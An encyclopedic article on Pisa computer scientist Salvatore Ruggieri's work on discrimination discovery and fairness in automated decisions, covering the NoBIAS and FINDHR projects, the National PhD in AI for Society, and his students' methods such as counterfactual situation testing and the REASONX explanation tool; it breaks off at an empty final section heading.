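# Salvatore Ruggieri's role in the NoBIAS training network and the FAIR research programme

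## Ruggieri and AI research in Pisa

Salvatore Ruggieri is a professor of computer science at the University of Pisa who studies discrimination in automated decisions such as credit scoring. He led Pisa's part in NoBIAS, an EU-funded doctoral network on bias in AI, and two work packages in FAIR, Italy's state-funded partnership for AI research. According to his curriculum vitae on the university's website, he has worked on discrimination since 2008 and became a full professor in December 2016. Another of his university pages lists a 1999 doctorate, whose thesis won a national prize in theoretical computer science. In January 2020 he was co-programme chair of FAT* 2020 in Barcelona, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. He now coordinates Italy's National PhD in AI for Society.

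The EU funded NoBIAS as an Innovative Training Network, a type of Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant that pays for a group of doctoral researchers at several institutions. Each institution employs its own as early-stage researchers. FAIR's money came through Italy's National Recovery and Resilience Plan (PNRR), which the EU's NextGenerationEU fund finances.

### Discrimination discovery

Ruggieri began working on the subject with two colleagues from his department, Dino Pedreschi and Franco Turini. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from past decisions. They showed that deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data does not guarantee fair rules, because other information can stand in for the deleted details. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) gave a longer treatment in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, which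 sets out a method for searching records of past decisions for evidence that a protected group fared worse. A protected group is one that the law protects from discrimination on a ground such as sex or ethnic origin.

The search has to go into detail because averages hide a great deal. A bank may treat women and men alike across all its loans and still make it very hard for older women to borrow for a car. The analyst therefore begins by listing the protected groups. An algorithm then runs through every combination of recorded characteristics that is common enough to count, treats each combination as a context (applicants who want to buy a used car, say), and compares the group's results in that context with everyone's. The measure is a ratio that the authors call extended lift:

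extended lift = refusal rate of the protected group in the context ÷ refusal rate of everyone in the context

In the paper's notation, this is conf(A,B → C) / conf(B → C), where A is the group, B the context and C the decision. Confidence, written conf, is the share of people matching the left side of the arrow who received the decision on the right.

One of their examples, with invented head counts, shows the arithmetic. Suppose 400 people in a city apply for credit and the bank refuses 100 of them, or 25%. Eighty of the applicants are black, and the bank refuses 60 of those, or 75%. The ratio is 75 ÷ 25 = 3. Comparing black applicants' share of the refusals (60%) with their share of all applicants (20%) gives the same ratio. Discrimination law often uses this second comparison, which shows a group's over-representation among those who lose out.

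"Everyone" includes the protected group itself, so the ratio understates the gap between the group and the rest. In the example, the bank refuses 40 of the other 320 applicants, or 12.5%, and the black applicants' rate is six times that. If a bank refuses a quarter of all applicants, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even if the bank refuses every member of the group. The mathematics does not determine the value, written α, at which a ratio counts as discriminatory, so the analyst has to choose it.

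The result of a discrimination test can also depend on whether it counts approvals or refusals. In a public set of 1,000 German credit records, Ruggieri and colleagues looked at women who were not single, wanted a used car and had no checking account. These women received a good credit rating 84.6% of the time, against 96.3% for everyone in the same circumstances, an unremarkable ratio of 0.88. For bad ratings, the figures were 15.4% and 3.7%, a ratio of 4.15. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore defined a stricter version of the test that uses the larger of the two ratios.

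The method can also detect discrimination when the records omit the protected characteristic. The standard case is redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank gives a bad rating to 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood, and census data show that 80% of the people there are black. Out of every 100 applicants, five avoid the bad rating. Even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black applicants receive it, or about 94%. If the city-wide rate is 25%, black applicants from this neighbourhood are at least 3.7 times as likely to get a bad rating as applicants across the city. The analyst can calculate this without knowing any applicant's ethnic origin, but must assume that the applicants are also 80% black.

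Such a ratio can rest on very few people. The figure of 4.15 is based on two women out of 13. Another reported ratio, of 9, concerns 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their job. Two of them had a bad rating, and both were over 52. When the search included patterns covering as little as 0.3% of the records, it returned 20 million rules that mention a protected group, and with that many comparisons some high ratios will occur by chance. A high ratio also does not establish that sex or race caused the refusal, since the group may differ from other applicants in ways the context leaves out. The method is best understood as a way to find possible discrimination that needs further investigation.

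### The KDD Lab

Ruggieri is a senior member of the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which has worked on data mining since 1999. The lab describes itself as a joint initiative of the university's computer science department and ISTI, an institute of the National Research Council, Italy's main public research body. Ruggieri's own page also lists a third partner, the Scuola Normale Superiore, a university-level school in Pisa with its own doctoral courses.

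Under this arrangement, the institution that holds a grant pays the doctoral student's salary, and whichever institution runs the doctoral course awards the degree. KDD Lab's projects drew on a PhD in Data Science that the Scuola Normale ran. The lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* records that a project led from the National Research Council issued a call for applicants together with that course. The title page of Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), a joint paper by NoBIAS researchers, lists two of its authors, Jose M. Alvarez and Laura State, with affiliations at both the Scuola Normale and the University of Pisa.

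### Pisa in the European projects

The lab's members took part in most of the large EU projects on trustworthy AI of the past decade, though in different roles. Pisa's largest share was in XAI, a project on explaining the decisions of "black box" models, whose workings people cannot read. The European Research Council (ERC) funded it through a grant to Fosca Giannotti of the National Research Council, worth €2.5 million over five years according to KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. According to its own list of ERC grants, the University of Pisa was a beneficiary, not the host, and Pedreschi was in charge of its part. Opendata, web and dolomites, a site that republishes EU project data, gives Pisa's original share as €1,022,000, about two-fifths of the total.

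Giannotti's proposal, as described in *Justifying AI decision making* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, begins with a man whose bank offers him very little credit and cannot explain why. The reason is the bad credit of his house's previous owner. The XAI project's main method for explaining such cases, LORE, generates artificial cases close to the one in question, runs them through the black box, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree gives the user a rule that accounts for the decision and shows changes to the input that would have reversed it. The project's publication list on CORDIS includes a 2019 paper on such explanations that Ruggieri co-wrote. XAI began in autumn 2019 and was due to end in September 2024, but its last reporting period ran to September 2025. By then, it had produced about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses, according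 to CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*.

TAILOR was a much broader project, a network meant to lay the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI by combining machine learning with reasoning and optimisation. It ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to *H2020*, a project record at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Linköping University's *TAILOR* lists 54 full partners, with Linköping as coordinator. According to the University of Pisa's *TAILOR*, Giuseppe Attardi led the Pisa team. Ruggieri led one task, on "Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design".

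Ruggieri also wrote the entry *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design* in the project's handbook. In it he sorts methods for fair AI by when developers apply them. Developers can clean the data before training, build a fairness criterion into the training itself, alter the trained model, or leave the model alone and correct its predictions as it makes them. The last approach also works for old software that nobody can replace. Ruggieri counts more than 20 competing definitions of fairness in computer science and notes that very few studies had examined whether the methods are usable in practice.

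Pisa was a minor partner in two other networks, under Pedreschi. HumanE-AI-Net, coordinated by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, aimed to develop AI that extends people's abilities and respects their autonomy. The University of Pisa's *HumanE-AI-Net* lists €340,000 for the university out of a €12.0 million budget, just under 3%. The project started in September 2020 and was planned to last three years, but the University of Bologna, another partner, records that it ran for four.

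SoBigData is a research infrastructure that provides shared data and tools for studying society through large datasets, on subjects such as migration and online misinformation. The National Research Council has coordinated it since it started in 2015. The second stage, SoBigData++, was planned for 2020 to 2023. The University of Pisa's *SoBigData-PlusPlus* lists a budget of €10.0 million for this stage, of which Pisa had €580,735. The infrastructure entered the official European roadmap in 2021, and a preparatory project has since worked towards giving it its own legal identity, according to *project SBD++*. Its Italian node also receives PNRR funding. Ruggieri lists HumanE-AI and SoBigData among the projects he has taken part in, but does not specify a position in either.

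### FINDHR

FINDHR is the project closest to Ruggieri's own subject, and he led Pisa's part of it. The University of Pisa's list of EU projects names him as principal investigator and the university as a beneficiary. The project dealt with discrimination in algorithmic hiring, where software filters or ranks job applicants, and especially with intersectional discrimination, which people face because of a combination of characteristics such as sex and origin. Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona coordinated it, and the budget was €3.3 million according to Ruggieri's curriculum vitae. The partners included two companies in the recruitment business, Adevinta and Randstad, as well as auditors of digital services and organisations that represent workers and women. AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* (2022, since updated) dates the project from November 2022 to January 2026.

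Part of the technical work depended on CVs donated by the public. When the donation campaign opened, Ruggieri told the University of Pisa's news service that the researchers wanted to generate artificial CVs from the real ones so that they could produce as many as they liked, change only a sensitive element such as sex, and see how that affected the ranking. About 1,100 people donated their CVs. Most of the CVs were in Spanish, according to CORDIS's mid-term report, *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, so results from the artificial CVs may not carry over to other labour markets.

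By the time it ended, FINDHR had released the artificial CVs and a Python package for checking and correcting rankings, both free of charge. It had also published a guide for software developers, a framework for auditing hiring systems, and a protocol for monitoring systems already in use. It explained its findings in plainer terms in toolkits and a manual for job seekers. Pisa ran the platform for the project's training, which consisted of a 30-hour course and a three-hour masterclass. FINDHR's *Expressions of interest* reports over 130 registrations for the course in 2024.

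The project also spoke to applicants in seven European countries. Many described rejections that arrived outside working hours, which made them doubt that a person had read their application. Some had changed the spelling of their names to seem more Western. The University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026) takes these accounts as proof that discrimination in automated hiring is "a lived reality for many". The accounts are good evidence of how applicants experience the process, but they cannot show how often the software was at fault, because applicants see neither the ranking nor the other candidates. Neither Amsterdam nor AlgorithmWatch gives figures on how many employers have adopted the tools.

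### The National PhD in AI for Society

Italy's National PhD in Artificial Intelligence began in 2021. It consists of five three-year doctorates with a common grounding in AI. Each specialises in one field of application and has its own lead university. Pisa leads the one on society. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence* lists the others as health (Campus Bio-Medico in Rome), agriculture and environment (Naples Federico II), security (Sapienza in Rome) and industry (the Polytechnic of Turin). The National Research Council collaborates in all five, and according to the University of Pisa's doctoral office, 61 universities and research institutions take part in the whole programme.

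The Society doctorate grew out of the PhD in Data Science in which the KDD Lab's students had enrolled, and all the partners in that course joined the new one. The Data Science PhD's *In Evidence* advertised 44 funded places in the first call, in July 2021. The lab's notice listed 43, three of which the lab paid for. For 2023–24, the University of Pisa offered 51, plus one with a company. Students work on subjects such as explainable AI and the social effects of algorithms, and the course covers the social sciences and economics as well as computing.

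Pedreschi was its first coordinator. He still held the post when he addressed new students on 20 November 2023, according to the programme of the University of Pisa's *National Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence Welcome Meeting* (2023), so Ruggieri took over after that date. The coordinator heads a board of professors who design and run the doctorate. For the 42nd cycle (Italy numbers its yearly doctoral intakes, and the 39th began in 2023), the University of Pisa lists Ruggieri as coordinator and Anna Monreale as his deputy. The board's members, some of them lawyers, come from Florence, Bologna, Trento, Bari and Rome, among other places. The University of Pisa's *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an outline from Pedreschi's time, suggests that the board deals with courses, theses, periods of research elsewhere, and funds.

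## How NoBIAS worked and what Pisa contributed

NoBIAS ("Artificial Intelligence without Bias") employed 15 doctoral researchers in six countries. Wolfgang Nejdl, director of the L3S Research Center at Leibniz University Hannover, coordinated the network, and Ruggieri led only the team in Pisa.

NoBIAS's *Publications* lists nine beneficiaries, the organisations that received the grant. Besides Hannover and Pisa, they were the universities of Southampton, Leuven and Klagenfurt, the Open University, the German social science institute GESIS, the Greek research centre CERTH and the German credit-rating company Schufa. Some pages list only eight, probably because Klagenfurt's part began only in April 2021. There were also twelve partner organisations, including the drug company AstraZeneca, the insurer Generali Italia and the bank NORD/LB. According to CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps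 researchers reduce AI bias*, each student was linked to a partner that applies AI in a field such as medicine, banking or recruitment. Students were meant to bring back practical cases from placements outside their home institution.

The students also trained together in computer science, law and social science. In the first two years they had an introductory week, a summer school, a week on European AI regulation and monthly talks. The NoBIAS summer school of September 2022 included a lecture on regulating biased AI in healthcare and a workshop on how online platforms moderate content. Nejdl reasoned that a computer scientist who knows the legal and social background can build a better tool.

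The research had three parts, which CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes:

- **Understanding bias in data** dealt with problems that exist before anyone trains a model. Simone Fabbrizzi, whose project was at CERTH, surveyed image collections and described "framing bias", in which the composition of a picture conveys a message of its own.
- **Mitigating bias in algorithms** dealt with ways to correct the data or to make a model weigh fairness against accuracy as it learns. Ioanna Papageorgiou in Hannover studied whether developers may lawfully process personal data in order to remove bias from it.
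- **Accounting for bias in results** dealt with problems that appear in use, for example when a lender turns a continuous score into a yes or no, or when the population changes. Carlos Mougan in Southampton used explanation methods to monitor models after their release.

### Money and dates

The EU covered the whole cost of €3,994,775, according to the University of Pisa's *NoBIAS*. Pisa received €522,999, or 13%, in line with its two of the 15 doctoral positions. Hannover, with three positions, received €758,365.

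The sources disagree about when the network ended. It started on 1 January 2020, and Pisa, L3S and Klagenfurt all give December 2023 as the end date. *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (2024) gives June 2024. The network's own researchers (Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues) wrote that paper, and a journal accepted it in January 2024. Most likely, December 2023 was the planned end and the EU then allowed six more months. Pisa's page would not show such a change, since the university last edited it in May 2023. Freie Universität Berlin's *NoBIAS* gives December 2024, which no other source supports.

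### What Pisa had to do

Two of Pisa's four main duties were to host doctoral projects, for which Ruggieri was the contact. Jose M. Alvarez worked on the causal analysis of bias in data, and Laura State worked on "declarative explanation", which uses logic to explain the decisions of black-box models.

Pisa also led the research report on bias in results, with contributions from Schufa, Southampton's law school and L3S. Leuven led the matching report on data, and the Open University led the one on algorithms. Schufa led a separate report on putting the work on results into practice.

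Pisa was also responsible for the network's policy advice. CORDIS links this task to Pisa's place in the working group for IEEE P7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. The group was drafting, among other things, a classification of types of bias. The plan was to introduce the doctoral researchers to the standard at their first summer school, then involve them in this and similar initiatives, where they could contribute their results and the cases from their placements.

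### The policy advice

Fourteen of the 15 doctoral researchers, all except Ioannis Koulierakis, wrote *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* with Ruggieri. The paper combines a guide to the literature with recommendations.

Alvarez and colleagues recommend asking who made a dataset, for what purpose and in what institution, a practice historians call source criticism. They also warn against blaming bias on the workers who label the data, since those workers follow other people's instructions, often for low pay and with little chance to ask questions.

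They want developers to involve the people a system will affect in its design, and to check how a correction for bias affects smaller groups. Their example is the gender pay gap, part of which is a wage penalty for motherhood. A correction based on sex alone could disadvantage men who care for children. Once a system is in use, its owners should keep monitoring it, because bias can change over time. They should also treat explanations of its decisions with care, because different methods can give different reasons for the same decision, which allows a company to present a misleading one. The authors add that in some cases the right choice may be not to use AI at all.

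The legal part begins with the difficulty of proving discrimination. A claimant must show that a protected characteristic caused the decision, but most AI models work from correlations. A model may also rely on a stand-in for ethnic origin, as in redlining, and the person it rejects may never find out. EU law protects only a fixed list of characteristics, and when the paper was written, the EU's Court of Justice had not recognised intersectional discrimination as a distinct kind.

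Checking whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group also raises a data protection problem, because the developer needs to know people's ethnic origin, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specially protects. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would allow developers to use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Alvarez and colleagues objected that the draft relied on terms such as "necessity" without clarifying what they meant in practice. Companies would have to interpret these terms themselves and could face heavy fines if they got it wrong. The authors therefore called for official guidance on specific methods of removing bias.

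They found many general principles. An inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch listed 167 sets of guidelines for automated decisions, only eight of them binding. The network's plan had tied the policy work to P7003, but the paper mentions it only once, in a list of standards and certification schemes.

The recommendations are sensible but broad, and few would settle what a particular company should do. *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short version, acknowledges that the choice of topics reflects what the students happened to be working on.

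### "Can We Trust Fair-AI?"

Ruggieri's clearest criticism of his own field came out of the same network. He wrote *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (2023) with Alvarez, State and two other Pisa colleagues for AAAI, a major AI conference. They question how far society can rely on fair-AI, meaning methods that measure or reduce unfair treatment by AI models. Their main complaint is that researchers too often reduce fairness to a single number and then optimise it.

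Reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply to a university are qualified. If the university admits exactly the qualified applicants, it treats equally qualified applicants the same but admits men at a higher rate. To make the rates equal, it has to turn away qualified men or admit unqualified women. Someone has to choose between the two definitions, because there is no mathematical way to decide which is right.

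Even with one definition, the result depends on how the analyst measures the gap. If a bank refuses 50% of women and 40% of men in one town, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.25. If it refuses 6% of women and 2% of men in another, the difference is 4 points but the ratio is 3. An analyst who compares differences will investigate the first town, while one who compares ratios will investigate the second.

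The authors raise four more general problems:

- **Missing outcomes.** Many measures compare a model's decisions with the correct ones, which often nobody knows. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.
- **Crude categories.** If a dataset records only "male" and "female", no test can detect unfairness to non-binary people. A model can also be fair to women and to black people overall and still be unfair to black women.
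- **Uncertain causes.** Correlations can mislead, but causal methods require a diagram of what influences what. Experts may disagree about the diagram, and some philosophers and lawyers doubt that it makes sense to treat race as a factor one could change while holding the rest of a person's life fixed.
- **Combinations.** Small technical choices, such as how to fill in missing values, affect fairness, and components that are fair separately can be unfair together. An analyst therefore has to test the whole system, including the people who use it.

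The authors give most space to a problem they call Yule's effect, after the statistician G. Udny Yule, who described it in 1903. A model can be fair on average and unfair everywhere. Suppose a model has to identify people with high incomes in two states, with these invented results:

| | Group A: high earners found | Group B: high earners found |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| State 2 | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
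| Both states | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Overall, the model finds 80% of the high earners in each group, so a national test shows no gap. Within each state the gap is 20 percentage points, but the two gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out.

The obvious remedy is to test each state separately, but splitting the data can hide part of a group's disadvantage. This happens, for example, if the group has worse access to education, employers select on education, and the analyst compares only people with the same education. The analyst has to know whether a factor passes on the effect of race, as education does here, or is only associated with race, as the authors take state of residence to be. This is often hard to tell. Splitting by several factors at once also produces a very large number of groups.

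Ruggieri and colleagues tested the effect on US census data. They trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and measured how much its success in finding high earners in each racial group differed from its overall success. They then applied a standard correction, setting a separate cut-off score for each racial group across the whole country. This reduced the average gap from 0.258 to 0.119, but it affected the states very differently. Asian people in Connecticut went from favoured to disadvantaged, while the reverse happened to people in the "other races" category in Idaho. In some states accuracy fell by as much as 10%. Correcting the model separately for five clusters of states with similar racial make-up lowered the average gap slightly further, to 0.105, with less loss of accuracy.

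These figures also support the use of fairness measures. The crude national correction, the paper's example of what can go wrong, still removed more than half of the average gap. The more careful version relied on the same measure and improved on the crude correction by only 0.014. Some of the changes in individual states may be due to chance, since groups such as "other races" in Idaho are probably small and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

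Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The closest to a defence is a position paper, *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (2025). It argues that well-defined measures are essential because people and AI systems can amplify each other's biases, turning small errors into large ones, though it accepts that existing measures are often incompatible. *Fair Enough?* (2023) is closer to Ruggieri's position. It warns that simple recipes lead people to trust automated decisions too much, or let companies pick whichever test makes them look good, but it does not dispute that fairness matters.

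The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title of Ruggieri's paper suggests. He and his colleagues needed measurement to find the problem in Connecticut, and they want developers to keep using it alongside other safeguards, such as consulting the people affected, explaining decisions and passing doubtful cases to a human. They acknowledge that passing cases to a human also has risks, because standard methods for choosing those cases can make the remaining decisions less fair.

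### Results

By December 2021, halfway through the planned four years, the students had published seven papers and attended 29 events, according to CORDIS. The final list in CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence without Bias* has 14 deliverables, the outputs promised to the EU, and 47 entries under publications, six of which were still unpublished manuscripts. Ruggieri is an author of 17 of the 47, though Pisa had only two of the 15 doctoral positions. The deliverables include a book on bias and a shared collection of open-source software for testing the network's methods.

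The evidence for wider influence comes from the people who ran the network. Nejdl told CORDIS it was a big project that "tried to push the state of the art". Gourab Kumar Patro, the project manager, said its findings could influence policy and improve industry practice, which is a hope rather than a result. He gave the example of a student who found that developers may collect racial data if they specify that they will use it only to reduce bias. The students' own policy paper, however, describes the law on this point as uncertain.

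CORDIS reports that NoBIAS "trained" 15 doctoral students but does not state how many completed their doctorates. The network's rules allowed students to submit their theses after the funding ended, so some of the 15 may not have graduated by then.

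## The doctoral students and their methods

According to his University of Pisa profile, Ruggieri supervises or co-supervises five doctoral students, and eight others have finished. The profile gives no names, but other public pages identify three of his students. Jose M. Alvarez and Laura State were Pisa's two NoBIAS researchers, and Marta Marchiori Manerba took the National PhD in AI for Society.

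### Jose M. Alvarez and counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez came to Pisa in November 2020, after building financial risk models at Deloitte in Belgium for more than three years. His student page, *Jose Manuel Alvarez*, lists Ruggieri as his supervisor. According to his CV of February 2024, he expected to finish his doctorate in data science at the Scuola Normale in May 2024. The CV also lists three-month visits to Schufa, Generali and KU Leuven. By 2025 he was working at KU Leuven.

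Ruggieri's earlier method searched for groups that fared badly, whereas Alvarez's main method starts with one person who complains of discrimination. Alvarez's method builds on situation testing, a legal technique that compares how a decision-maker treats similar people from different groups. A data-mining version from 2011 applies the technique to past decisions. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, software finds the women and the men in the records whose finances are most like hers and compares how often the bank refused each group.

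This comparison ignores any effect that being a woman has already had on her finances. If women earn less because of their sex, a man with the same salary is a poor guide to how the bank would have treated her as a man. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this criticism of discrimination tests in general. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) therefore compares the woman with men who resemble her counterfactual, the person she would have been if she were male. Both NoBIAS and FAIR funded the paper.

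The method has five steps:

1. The analyst writes down a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes. In the paper's loan example, sex affects salary and account balance, and salary also affects the balance. The bank's software uses only salary and balance.
2. The analyst builds the counterfactual. The equations account for part of the woman's salary and balance, and the analyst treats the rest as particular to her. Keeping that part fixed, the analyst changes her sex to male and recalculates. In the example, her salary rises from $35,000 to $50,796, and her balance from under $8,000 to $13,852.
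3. Software finds the women in the records who are closest to her real profile, and an equal number of men who are closest to the counterfactual one. Closeness is the average gap across all the characteristics, with each gap scaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. The analyst subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's.
5. A statistical test checks whether chance could easily explain the difference.

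The test calculates a lower bound for the difference:

lower bound = (w − m) − 1.645 × √[(w(1 − w) + m(1 − m)) ÷ k]

Here w and m are the refusal rates of the women and the men, and k is the number of people in each group. If the lower bound is above zero, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

In an invented example, the analyst looks at ten people in each group. The bank refused eight of the ten women most similar to the complainant and seven of the ten men with finances like hers, but only three of the ten men who resemble her counterfactual.

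| | Women refused | Men refused | Difference | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 points | −22 points |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50 points | +18 points |

The difference is significant in the counterfactual test but not in the ordinary one. But the formula is only approximate for groups this small. If the bank refused all ten women and none of the men, the formula would give a difference of exactly 100 points with no uncertainty. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to more exact methods for small groups.

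#### What the experiments found

Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. They built a disadvantage for women into the salaries and balances. Their imaginary bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance came to more than $225,000. (The woman earning $35,000 would fail even as a man, with a total of about $120,000.)

With 15 neighbours on each side, counterfactual situation testing flagged 288 women, and the difference was significant for 272 of them. Ordinary situation testing flagged 55, and the difference was significant for 44. In the cases that only the new method found, the bank had refused on average 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals. The ordinary test missed these cases because it compared women who were too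 poor for a loan with men who were equally poor.

The higher count does not show that the new method is more accurate. The experiment used the same equations to create the disadvantage and to remove it, so the method worked from an exact model of the causes, which an analyst with real records would not have.

They then used real data on 21,790 applicants to US law schools, with an invented admission rule based on grades and test scores that admitted only 2.3% of them. For race, again with 15 neighbours, the new method flagged 256 non-white applicants and the ordinary one flagged 33. For sex, the totals were almost the same (78 and 77), but more of the ordinary method's cases were significant (57 against 43). The choice of method therefore mattered much more for race than for sex, probably because the assumed causal model gives race a larger effect on grades and scores.

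The same data allowed a test of intersectional discrimination. Only eight non-white women showed a gap for race and also, separately, for sex, but 130 showed a gap when non-white women were treated as a group of their own. A woman who had to prove both kinds of discrimination separately would usually fail. In most of these cases, though, race accounts for nearly all of the gap. Among the women flagged only by the combined test, average refusal rates were 93% and 23% in the separate test for race and 96% and 94% in the one for sex, so many of these women could have brought a complaint about race alone.

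The method also finds cases that meet counterfactual fairness, a popular standard that requires a model to give a person and their counterfactual the same decision. In the loan data, 376 women failed that standard. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added 15 neighbours on each side, they found a gap for 44 more. These women were typically close to the bank's cut-off. The bank treated each woman and her male counterfactual alike, but it refused about a third of the women around her and none of the men around him. The first version of the paper, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), sketched a proof that this can happen.

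#### The dependence on a causal model

The result depends on the equations being right. If they exaggerate how much being a woman lowers pay, the counterfactual man's pay will be too high, and the method will find discrimination where there is none. If they omit the effect, the method becomes ordinary situation testing. The authors also assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, which they admit is hard to check.

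Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a biased causal model gives biased results, but argue that there may be no single true model of human behaviour, and that experts and the people concerned should agree on one for the case at hand. They add that discrimination testing already relies on a disputed judgement about who counts as similar to whom.

This could work for a regulator or for a bank checking its own software. In a lawsuit, the two sides would have strong reason to disagree about the equations, since the choice could decide the case. The authors leave to future work the question of how much the results change when several models are plausible.

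There is also the practical difficulty that a borrower repays a loan from her actual salary, whatever she would have earned as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that a bank might successfully defend its use of salary and balance in court, and that society has an interest in banks staying solvent. They present a positive result only as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

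### Laura State and REASONX

State's thesis, *Explainability requirements and a declarative explanation tool*, is dated 24 October 2024. The Scuola Normale's record lists Ruggieri and his colleague Franco Turini as external supervisors. The thesis covers what the law requires of explanations and presents a new tool for producing them. It also tests existing explanation methods on a model that estimates access to electricity in Senegal from mobile phone data. State now works at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin.

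The tool is REASONX, short for "reason to explain". Like LORE, it produces contrastive explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Its main advance is letting users add their own conditions and ask again.

REASONX works on a decision tree, a model that reaches its result through a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Reason to explain* (2023), the first paper on the tool, this tree can be the model that made the decision or a simpler one that imitates a black box. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give the fullest account in *REASONX*.

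A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose a bank's tree approves two kinds of application and refuses all others:

- income of at least €40,000 and a loan of at most €20,000
- income below €40,000 and a loan of at most €8,000

A bank refuses a €15,000 loan to an applicant who earns €34,000. REASONX turns every path through the tree into linear constraints, which are inequalities like the ones above. The user enters the applicant's details in the same form. A solver combines them with each path that leads to approval and looks for the smallest change that satisfies all the conditions. Here, the applicant would qualify by earning €6,000 more on one path or borrowing €7,000 less on the other.

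The user can now add background knowledge that the tree does not contain. If the applicant cannot earn more at the moment, the user adds the condition "new income = old income". This contradicts the first path, so only the €8,000 loan remains. If the applicant needs at least €10,000, the user adds that too, and REASONX reports that there is no answer. Withdrawing the income condition then makes the first path available again. Other conditions might state that a person's age can only increase or that their birthplace cannot change.

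The user can also leave out details. If the example gives the applicant's income but no loan amount, REASONX can return the range of loans the bank would approve, up to €8,000. Most other tools need a complete description of one person.

REASONX can also compare two models. State and colleagues split a set of US census records in half and trained a tree on each half to predict who earns more than $50,000, imitating a company that retrains its model on new data. For one person whom both trees classed as a lower earner, a capital gain just above $5,095.50 was enough to change the first tree's prediction, but changing the second tree's prediction took a gain of more than $5,119. A bank that retrains its model may therefore refuse a customer who has done what the earlier explanation suggested.

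When the tree only approximates a black box, its explanations can be wrong where the two disagree. In one example, a small tree agreed with a more complex model on 92% of new records, so it would have explained the wrong decision in the other 8%. REASONX can check for this by generating 10,000 artificial cases that fit an explanation and counting how often the black box gives the expected result. Some of these cases may be unrealistic, because the software doesn't account for how characteristics go together in real people.

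The tool is also meant for developers, who operate it by writing Python code. A bank customer would need someone else to run it.

### The Explanation Dialogues

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, including Ruggieri and Turini, contacted about thirty experts on AI and EU data protection law for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), to find out what lawyers think of current explanation methods. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

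The participants played the legal adviser of an imaginary bank. The bank's model, which the researchers had trained on German credit records, had refused two customers as high-risk, one of them wrongly. All nine experts saw a chart of the characteristics that mattered most to the model overall, made with a widely used tool called SHAP. Each expert also saw two of these three explanations of the individual decisions:

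- a SHAP chart for that customer
- a table from a tool called DiCE, showing changes that would have led to approval
- a pair of rules from LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different result

The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. The researchers wanted to know whether the explanations would help customers use that right.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The overall chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought DiCE's table would help a customer contest a refusal, but most did not think it would show whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert found LORE's rules clearer than the other explanations, while another thought them "too difficult for a random bank consumer". Whether the model had classified the customer correctly made little difference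 to the experts' answers.

In the interviews, the experts asked for plain text alongside the charts. One suggested a short explanation with more detail for anyone who wants it. Two said the bank should justify its decision as well as explain how the model reached it. Contrastive explanations do little to justify a decision, because a customer may learn how to get a loan next time without learning whether the bank was entitled to refuse this one.

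State's thesis concludes that none of the explanations complies with the GDPR. The later paper more cautiously describes the results on compliance as mixed, which fits the evidence better. The study collected the opinions of nine people, only four of whom assessed LORE, and lawyers still disagree about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

State and colleagues did not show REASONX to the experts. It would meet some of the experts' requests, because users can add background knowledge and ask follow-up questions. But its answers are still rules and numbers, which do not give a legal reason for a decision.

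### Marta Marchiori Manerba

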